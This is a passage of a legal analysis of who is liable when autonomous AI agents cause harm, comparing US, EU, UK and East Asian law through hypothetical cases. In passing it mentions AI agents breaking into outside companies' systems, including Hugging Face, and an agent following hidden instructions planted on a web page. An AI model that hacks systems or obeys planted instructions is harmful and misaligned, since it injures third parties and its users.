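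Courts can make causation easier to prove. When a seller fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the buyer would have heeded a proper warning. They could similarly presume that a user would have read a confirmation screen, although a company could answer that many experienced users switch such screens off. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers the difficulty of proving causation a strong reason to abandon negligence for AI, since a victim can seldom prove that one more round of testing would have prevented her injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, as they did for people with cancers from asbestos.

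A missing approval step is easier to prove than missing tests because the plaintiff can use the log to show that the agent sent the order without ever displaying the dose. The plaintiff doesn't have to trace the error through the model.

### Losses that tort law leaves out

Product liability generally doesn't cover pure economic loss, and neither does ordinary negligence unless the parties have a contract or another special relationship. Ramakrishnan illustrates the odd results this can produce with a trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving stock tips. Someone who loses money on the tips has no claim against the trader, however foreseeable the loss. Under current doctrine, the same rule protects a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a stranger.

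Ramakrishnan would fix this with a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that behave in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. A 2023 decision by New York's highest court offers some support, since it allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible. But the proposal is narrow. It would not help a buyer whose agent bought tickets for the wrong date, because the same mistake by a person would not be a crime or an intentional tort.

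### Routes beside product liability

Negligence can apply where product liability does not, such as when thieves steal a poorly guarded model, when a developer gives a model away without a commercial purpose, or when a company uses a system only for its own work. But the victim has to show what the developer did wrong, and few people outside the AI companies have the expertise to explain it to a jury. Many of those who do used to work at one of these companies and may still own its shares.

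Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule. A plaintiff who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Behaviour might qualify if it would be seriously unlawful for a human or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care, although a stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had. Courts already draw similar inferences when, for example, a new product fails in a way that sound products don't.

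No court has adopted the rule for AI, but it would probably affect autonomous agents most. If an agent only drafts, the user takes the harmful action, and the developer can blame the user for approving the draft. But when the agent acts alone, its log may record the entire malfunction. Victims could then settle for more, because the company could no longer count on them running out of money before they found an expert.

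Courts could also treat an agent as the representative of whoever uses it. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, and some scholars would extend this rule to AI. Ramakrishnan doubts that the rule would work well for AI. If an agent defrauds a stranger while buying party supplies, it has arguably acted outside its job, and then neither the user nor the developer would owe anything. Courts would also have to decide whether the software had acted carelessly, often with no comparable human to compare it with.

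*Mobley v. Workday* comes closest to this idea, but it treats the software's vendor, not the software, as the agent. Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. Her reasoning would not apply in the same way to a vendor whose tool merely applied an employer's own criteria. The ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated, and it rests on employment statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so it won't apply directly to other injuries. But it does tie a vendor's exposure to liability to how much of the decision its customers delegate.

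California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. In Case B, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody told the agent to change the dose, but it could argue that the patient ignored the label. AB 316 creates no new claim and does not settle how developer, deployer and user should share the damages. Its main effect is on incentives, because if autonomy were a defence, a company could reduce its liability by making its agents more autonomous.

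### The federal position

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

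This policy's weakness is that existing law has gaps where agents are most autonomous. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent that acts by itself. According to Stanciuc, Weil fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under current law. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm, but this demand doesn't give victims a right to sue.

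The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers, so they would not have to argue state by state over whether software is a product. Two 2026 proposals address AI agents and strict liability for developers.

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would create a safe harbour: developers who published technical documentation would be immune from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their tools. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

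A broad enough act of Congress could abolish state tort law, though an executive order can't. Such an act would put the administration's two aims in conflict, because the lawsuits the administration relies on for safety are mostly brought under state law.

### The three cases

Whether exposure rises with autonomy depends mainly on what kind of harm the agent does.

| Case | Product liability claim | Main obstacle | Effect of more autonomy on exposure in tort |
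|---|---|---|---|
| A: tickets for the wrong date | Probably fails | The buyer lost only money | Small |
| B: wrong dose of medicine | Good prospects | Proving that a check would have prevented the injury | Large |
| C: break-in at another company | Fails if the developer only used the model internally | No sale, and no physical damage | Small, unless courts or Congress create a new duty |

The patient in Case B has a bodily injury and can propose a simple alternative, in which the agent shows her the new dose. A suit with similar facts began in October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT for designing the schedule on which she reduced her anti-seizure medicine. In that case a person still had to follow the advice. If an agent ordered the pills itself, the developer would have one fewer opportunity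 to blame someone else.

An agent's autonomy can considerably change how much its developer owes. Suppose a patient's injury is worth $200,000 in a state that divides damages according to fault. If the patient had approved the wrong dose on a clear screen, a jury might put 40% of the fault on her, 20% on the pharmacy and 40% on the developer, which would pay $80,000. If the agent had acted alone, the patient's share might fall to 10% for not reading the label, and the developer's might rise to 70%, or $140,000. The developer's total liability could still fall if the autonomous version made fewer than four-sevenths as many mistakes, and evidence of that would also help it defend the design.

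The ticket buyer in Case A can argue just as persuasively that the agent should have asked first, but tort law mostly doesn't cover her kind of loss. She has to rely on her contract with the company and on consumer-protection rules. Tort law alone therefore gives the developer of a shopping agent little reason to add a confirmation screen.

The developer in Case C may face the least liability, even though the case involves the most autonomy. If the developer was only testing its model, it had sold nothing, so product liability does not apply. Ramakrishnan discusses an almost identical example, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database and does no damage, but the company must spend heavily to understand the threat. Tort law currently gives that company no way to recover its losses, even if the developer was careless.

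## How exposure differs in the European Union, Britain and East Asia

American courts are still deciding, case by case, whether an AI agent is a product, but the EU has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lists software among the products whose makers must pay for harm caused by defects, even if no one was careless. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026. A correction moved the start date a day earlier, from the original "after 9 December", according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Products already on the market before the start date stay under the 1985 directive.

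### What counts as a product, and who made it

The EU's product liability directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's phone or in the developer's data centre, and whether or not the user pays for it. It exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not defective even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, which injured a reader who tried it. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer about a drug dose is also information. That argument looks much weaker for an agent that orders the pills, since the directive's preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

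A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. A pharmacy chain that puts its brand on a health agent it bought from a start-up is therefore liable as if it had built the agent. If the chain uses the agent under the start-up's name, the chain is not the manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the agent. The company that trained the underlying model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and an injured patient can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This removes much of the "many hands" problem, because she can sue the seller of the finished agent without working out which part failed.

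### Which losses count

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of private data. Under the old directive, victims bore the first €500 of property damage themselves, but the new one removes that deduction (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). National governments also may not cap total liability.

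The rule on data matters for agents that manage files. If an agent tidying a laptop deletes a family's photographs, the developer must pay to recover them, unless the family can restore them from a backup for free. If it deletes a freelancer's client records, she has no claim under the directive. Oddly, she can claim for damage to a laptop she uses for both work and personal purposes, but not for the loss of data she uses even partly for work.

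Otherwise the directive excludes pure economic loss. The patient in Case B can recover lost wages because they follow from her injury, but the ticket buyer in Case A can't recover the $3,000. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article from a French AI news site, contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details. The directive would not move those losses to the company that sold the agent.

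### Autonomy and the meaning of defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to propose a safer design, as many American states require. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore gains little by arguing that nobody programmed the agent to change the dose.

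An approval step also protects the developer less than it might in the United States. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when they lose concentration. If most users click through a confirmation screen without reading it, a court could still find the agent defective. The screen might reduce the damages, though, because a court may take the patient's carelessness into account.

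It is less clear what will count as a defect under this strict liability. Suppose a health agent gets one order in 10,000 wrong. If people are entitled to expect the right dose every time, each error is a defect that the developer must pay for. The developer then has a reason to limit how many orders the agent places, which solves Shavell's problem of too much activity. But a court might instead compare the agent with human pharmacists and decide that it is safe enough if it errs less often than they do. The developer would then pay for none of the remaining errors, much as under negligence. The first reading seems closer to the directive, whose example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, which is defective even if most other bottles stay intact. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court decisions will show when a software error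 leads to compensation.

Developers also remain responsible after the sale. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can send updates, which covers nearly every commercial agent.

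An update that makes an agent more autonomous could create a new product in law. Suppose a developer sells an agent that asks before it reorders medicine, then removes that step a year later. Unless safety legislation sets a different test, the change is a "substantial modification" if it increases the risk and alters the product's original performance or purpose in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee. The developer then faces a new ten-year period of liability. An agent sold before December 2026 could apparently come under the new rules this way. Developers therefore have a reason to include future increases in autonomy in their first risk assessment. That could make them think about the risks early, but it could also produce standard wording that nobody reads.

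A court can't find a product defective solely because the company later released a better version, so a developer can add a confirmation screen after an accident without conceding that the earlier agent was defective.

### Proving the claim

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence. The patient in Case B might ask for the agent's log and the results of dosage tests. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. They may also make the developer compile evidence into a new document, which is useful when the log runs to millions of lines. If the patient still can't prove every step, the court may presume part of her case.

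| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose evidence that it must disclose | The agent was defective |
| The agent did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The agent was defective |
| The agent obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The agent was defective |
| The agent was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
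| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely | Whatever she showed to be likely |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The third resembles the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law, except that a European developer can't avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care. For the last presumption, the preamble lists machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and the claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system's inner workings.

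The presumption about causation could change the result in Case B. In the American example, a claimant who blamed a missing confirmation screen lost if only 40% of people would have noticed the error on it. A European patient could argue that the wrong dose was itself the defect. Hospitalization is a typical result of a wrong dose, so she would not have to prove that she would have read a screen.

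### What the developer can argue

Terms of service can't limit the developer's liability to the injured person, and the developer can't reduce its payment by blaming a third party. In the earlier example of an injury worth 200,000, this time in euros, the developer owes €120,000 if the patient approved the wrong dose and the court puts 40% of the fault on her. It owes €180,000 if the agent acted alone and her share falls to 10%. The pharmacy was 20% at fault in both versions, so the developer can try to recover €40,000 from it under national law. In the EU the developer therefore bears the risk that the pharmacy can't pay, whereas in an American state that divides damages by fault, the patient would have to collect the pharmacy's share herself.

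The most important defence for AI developers is to prove that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect. A developer's own ignorance is irrelevant, and if the product remains under its control, knowledge that becomes accessible after the sale also counts. Herbosch argued that developers can generally foresee the type of mistake an agent will make but not the particular mistake.

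In 2001 an English judge heard a case brought by people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first had no test to find the infected bags. The judge rejected the development-risks defence because the risk itself was known. He was applying Britain's version of the 1985 directive, so his ruling doesn't bind EU courts. If they reason the same way, though, the defence will give developers little protection when agents make familiar kinds of error.

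### Twenty-seven national laws

Each member state must change its own law to carry out a directive, and many are late. By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law. Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that parliament would vote on 8 October, and Nicolas reports that the resulting act applies to apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill as of 4 December.

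The delays matter because a victim generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive. In a country without the new law, she has to sue under the old one, where the status of software is much less certain.

Most governments are keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden as keeping it. Finland has never had the defence, and its draft omits it. Reed Smith notes that Hungary limits the defence for medicines and Germany excludes genetically engineered products from it. None of these exceptions concerns AI. Finland may also make proof easier, because its draft, like Sweden's, uses less demanding language than the directive's "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this, because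 governments generally may not give victims more or less protection than it provides.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

National law still governs claims based on carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make those claims easier when AI was involved. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. It would not have introduced strict liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

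The debate resumed after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. On 22 October, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called withdrawing the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law. Stanciuc notes that parts of that act are not yet in force, and that Kokalari led Parliament's work on the package that weakened it and delayed a core part.

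Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology department, agrees with Kokalari that the AI Act is enough. But the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, who belongs to the centre-right, was among the members who see gaps in the law.

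Van Sparrentak's comparison makes existing law look weaker than it is. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a company whose AI agent injures someone is already in much the same position as the maker of the charger. The directive leaves a gap in cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim is a company and the system was still in testing. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2026, but a fine would not pay for the victim's investigation.

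Reviving the 2022 proposal would fill only part of the gap. Hugging Face might find it easier to prove carelessness, but national law would still decide whether it could recover the cost of an investigation. French tort law treats financial loss much like other harm, while German law compensates it only in narrower circumstances. Van Sparrentak's idea goes further because it would cover testing directly. Some national politicians are also taking up the question. In November, Dassen put a motion to the Dutch parliament on liability for damage caused by AI models (*Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid*, 2026).

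### Britain

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the old European directive, and Parliament did not replace the Act after Brexit. The Act makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but defines a product as "any goods or electricity". An agent inside a medicine dispenser probably qualifies as part of the dispenser, but one that runs in a data centre may fall outside the definition, because English courts have been reluctant to treat software without a physical carrier as goods. The patient in Case B might therefore have to prove negligence.

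Even if the Act applies, English judges have disagreed about how strict it is. In the hepatitis C case, the judge refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the infection. In a 2016 case about a fractured hip implant, another judge thought a court could weigh a product's benefits and the feasibility of a safer design. Under the second approach, the dispute over an agent would look much like an American one, and an approval step would be the obvious safer design.

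The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025, partly because the 1987 Act predates modern software and AI. Any change would need legislation. The law is about to diverge within the United Kingdom. The law firm CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, even though it is outside the EU. A patient in Belfast harmed by a cloud-based agent could then have a strict liability claim, while a patient in Liverpool might have to prove carelessness.

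### China, Japan and South Korea

China's Civil Code and Product Quality Law also make producers strictly liable for defective products. The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale, and a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property. It too has a defence for undiscoverable defects.

The Hangzhou Internet Court declined to apply these rules to a chatbot in a ruling that became public in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user false information about a university's campus and, when he objected, offered him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the chatbot was a service, so the user had to prove fault, and that its offer of money did not bind the company. The developer won because it had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical steps to reduce them. In the EU,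 such warnings can't protect a developer from liability if its product is defective.

The ruling does not settle how Chinese courts will treat agents. Nobody was injured, Chinese courts don't generally have to follow one another's decisions, and the court relied partly on the fact that chatbot answers are not usually very dangerous. That reason would be much weaker if an agent ordered the wrong medicine. But the court also reasoned that a developer has limited control over what its model generates. If judges extend this to agents, developers could cite an agent's autonomy in their defence, the kind of defence that California's AB 316 rules out.

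Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 and South Korea's of 2000 both define a product as a manufactured or processed movable thing. This definition covers the software in a robot or a medicine dispenser as part of the machine, but probably not a cloud-based agent. Under the Korean act, a court presumes a defect if the victim shows that the harm happened in normal use, came from something under the manufacturer's control and would not ordinarily happen without a defect. A manufacturer that knew of a defect and did nothing may owe up to three times the loss if someone dies or is seriously injured. A manufacturer also loses the defence for undiscoverable defects if it should have noticed the defect after the sale and failed to act.

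For most agents, then, a Japanese or Korean victim has to prove fault. The general tort rules in both countries can cover lost money as well as injury, so the buyer in Case A has at least an arguable claim. A company selling there has more reason to worry about autonomy in machines than in software.

### The three cases compared

| Case | European Union | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
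| A: tickets for the wrong date | Outside the directive; contract and consumer law may help | Tort claim probably fails | Outside the 1987 Act; negligence claim unlikely to succeed | Buyer must prove fault or rely on the contract |
| B: wrong dose of medicine | Strong claim without proof of carelessness | Good prospects, if the court treats the agent as a product | Negligence claim available; strict liability doubtful for cloud software | Strict liability if the agent is a product, fault if it is a service |
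| C: break-in at another company | Outside the directive; national negligence rules differ | Probably fails | Investigation costs hard to recover | Company must prove fault, and recovery is uncertain |

One would expect strict liability to affect Case B strongly and the other two hardly at all, so that companies allow agents the least autonomy where people could get hurt. European law fits this expectation well. In the earlier examples, the ticket agent caused about $3 of expected harm per order and the health agent about $4. Although these amounts are similar, the directive covers different kinds of harm differently. The ticket agent's developer would owe nothing, while the health agent's developer might owe almost the full amount. A company that cared only about this directive would therefore set limits on autonomy by the kind of harm, letting the ticket agent pay unsupervised but making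 the health agent show the dose.

In the EU, property damage and data loss create the same type of exposure as bodily injury, as when an agent turns off the heating in winter and the pipes burst, or erases a family's photographs. The ceiling can also apply to particular tasks rather than a whole product. A developer worried about Case B can stop its agent from ordering medicine but still let it book flights.

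The cases differ less outside the EU, because the patient may have to prove fault too, but she still has a better claim than the ticket buyer or the hacked company. None of this shows that companies respond to their liability exposure.

No company appears to have named liability law as its reason for releasing a less autonomous agent in the EU than elsewhere. Companies have withheld AI products from Europeans, but they blamed other rules. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in the EU and cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta, during a dispute over personal data, held back a model that could process images and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both decisions were about whether to release a product in the EU, rather than how much it could do without approval.

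The revised directive is too new for its effects to be known. Some evidence could emerge because the new liability rules will reach some member states months before others, while the AI Act and EU data protection law apply in all of them. If a company made its health agent ask for approval in Germany but not in Spain, liability would be a likely explanation. But most companies probably won't build separate versions for neighbouring countries, and if a company restricted its agent across the whole EU, the cause would still be hard to identify.

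## Consumer-protection rules and agents that spend money

The ticket buyer in Case A is unlikely to succeed in tort because she lost only money. Consumer-protection law deals mostly with financial losses, such as losses from hidden fees and unauthorized charges. A regulator can also act before anyone loses anything and can seek an order requiring the company to change the product, whereas a tort claimant usually receives only damages.

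### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A small loss counts as substantial if enough people suffer it.

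If a company advertises that its shopping agent always checks before paying, and the agent doesn't, deception is easy to show. Unfairness is harder to show against a company that openly sells an agent that pays without asking. The unfairness test resembles the risk-utility test in product liability, but the company can also argue that users could have avoided the loss by leaving the confirmation screen on.

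The closest precedents are the FTC's cases about children's purchases in mobile apps. After a parent entered a password in Apple's store, a child could keep buying for 15 minutes. Apple settled in 2014, agreeing to refund at least $32.5m and to obtain customers' express, informed consent before charging them. Amazon fought a similar case and lost in 2016. An agent with a saved card is in much the same position as the child, since the account holder enabled payment but never agreed to the particular purchase. One difference favours the developer, which is that a user who tells an agent to buy tickets expects it to spend money, whereas many parents didn't know their child could keep buying.

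Some FTC orders have changed products more drastically. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 and to stop comparing its service to a human lawyer without evidence, but it could keep selling the software. A company accused of deception can often comply by rewriting its advertising, without making its agent less autonomous.

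A company's first FTC case may threaten its product design more than its finances. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC cannot use its quickest route through the courts to obtain refunds, though slower routes remain. If the first case ends in an order, a company that later violates it can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design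 of its models. This statement links a regulator to product design more directly than the general warnings in Anthropic's prospectus do. However, a subpoena is not an accusation, and the investigation concerns safety incidents rather than unwanted purchases.

Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it. The agency's priorities change with politics, so a developer can't estimate its legal exposure from the statute alone. In December 2025, for example, the FTC cancelled its own order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the Trump administration's AI policy.

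### The states and the California suits

State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and eight of them sued OpenAI under those laws in October. Such suits can change products. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Meta settled with nearly every state in August for $18bn and also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Those measures concerned teenagers' use of social media, however, not what software may do unsupervised.

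In September, Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November.

On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. The four nonprofits want the judge to stop all five defendants from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

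The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws, because a practice that violates another law is "unlawful" under this one. Swenson describes the alleged violations as endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. Both resemble California's definition of a nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

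- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- putting AI into use that could cause a catastrophe
- putting AI into use that breaks into other people's computers
- putting AI into use that its developer may be unable to control

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm, and relies heavily on their executives' own warnings about AI. Private plaintiffs can sue under this California law only if the practice cost them money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, which may be enough, since California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The law doesn't give private plaintiffs damages, so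 the suit adds little to the companies' financial exposure.

A judge will probably hesitate to freeze five companies' research under a general consumer statute. The court would have to decide what counts as a catastrophic risk and then supervise work that few outsiders understand. An order would be a legal ban rather than a liability ceiling.

California's own suit gives a court a more manageable task. California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced it within days, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. "Abatement"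 means removing the nuisance, which can be expensive. California courts once made paint manufacturers pay into a fund to clear lead paint from old houses. This suit arises from the break-in at Hugging Face, so consumer law may cover a case like Case C, which tort law mostly doesn't. But the penalties would go to the state, not to Hugging Face.

### Case A: the bank

None of these suits would return the ticket buyer's $3,000. She would probably start with her bank, but American payment rules are unfavourable to her. Under federal rules for debit cards and bank accounts, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments by anyone to whom the customer gave access, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, the customer is fully liable if,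 for example, a relative or colleague with access exceeds the authority she gave them. If courts treat an agent like that relative, the ticket buyer must pay for everything it bought before she notified the bank.

How much she owes depends heavily on the classification. If a thief had stolen her card and spent the $3,000, she would owe at most $50 if she reported the theft within two business days of learning about it, and usually at most $500 if she took longer. Credit cards also have a $50 limit for unauthorised use, but it doesn't cover spending by someone who appears to have the cardholder's authority, as an agent with her card details probably does. The case is harder if a criminal hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them. The bank could argue that she gave the agent access, and she could answer that the criminal made the payment. The law on this appears to be unsettled.

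Banks have begun to warn customers about giving AI agents access to their accounts. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts because they were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). There is less evidence of what he said about losses. *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026), an article from the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., reproduces a post on X in which Dimon warns that responsibility for misuse "could shift", which the outlet interprets as a shift from the bank to the customer. Bank of America was clearer, asking customers not to share their passwords with AI assistants and saying they could be responsible for the resulting activity, subject to consumer protections (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America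 is begging customers not to hand their passwords*).

A bank can't use its terms to take away a customer's federal rights. It also can't make her liable for more of a thief's payments because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. A bank's warning is therefore mostly a statement of how it reads existing law, and that reading looks fairly strong when the customer deliberately gave an agent her login.

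Under European law, liability for a payment depends first on whether the customer consented to it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer is liable for at most €50 after a theft, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. Giving her password to an agent might count as gross negligence. European banks can't simply copy JPMorgan's ban, because a licensed payment company may start payments from a customer's account with her consent, and the bank needs an objective, documented security reason to refuse it. An agent can therefore lawfully reach the account by working through such a company.

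The EU also requires customers to confirm most online payments by authenticating themselves with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Their approval must apply to a specific amount and payee. The rules exempt some small payments, repeated payments and payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted.

This would have done little for the ticket buyer. Her bank would have shown her the correct theatre and price, but not the date. By approving, she would have authorised the payment and lost her claim to a refund from the bank. A payment screen can help a buyer notice that an agent has ordered 20 tickets instead of two, but it isn't designed to show that the tickets are for the wrong night.

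### Case A: the theatre

A consumer who tries to cancel a purchase made by her AI agent may find that it binds her. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The official comments describe such software as a tool of whoever uses it and discuss the possibility of programs that learn from experience.

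The act does let a person cancel a transaction if she makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system and has no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. No contract can remove this right. It would help someone who typed the wrong date into a theatre's website that had no review page. In Case A, though, the buyer's own agent made the error, and the theatre's website may well have shown the agent a review page that it failed to read properly.

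She would then need the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps if the other side had no reason to suspect one. A theatre can't tell from an order for two Thursday tickets that the buyer wanted Friday. In 2024 the UN's trade-law commission adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which similarly protects a party from its system's unexpected action only if the other side knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected. Countries have to enact it before it binds anyone.

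Courts have also struggled to decide whose knowledge counts when both sides use software. In 2020 Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software and upheld the trades. That approach will be hard to apply to AI agents, because no programmer chose the particular action.

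European consumers can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online function for doing so. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the user can send them back, perhaps at her own cost. But the right doesn't cover passenger transport or leisure events on a specific date, so some of the purchases that people most want to delegate are the hardest to undo. The EU's highest court applied the events exception to concert tickets in 2022.

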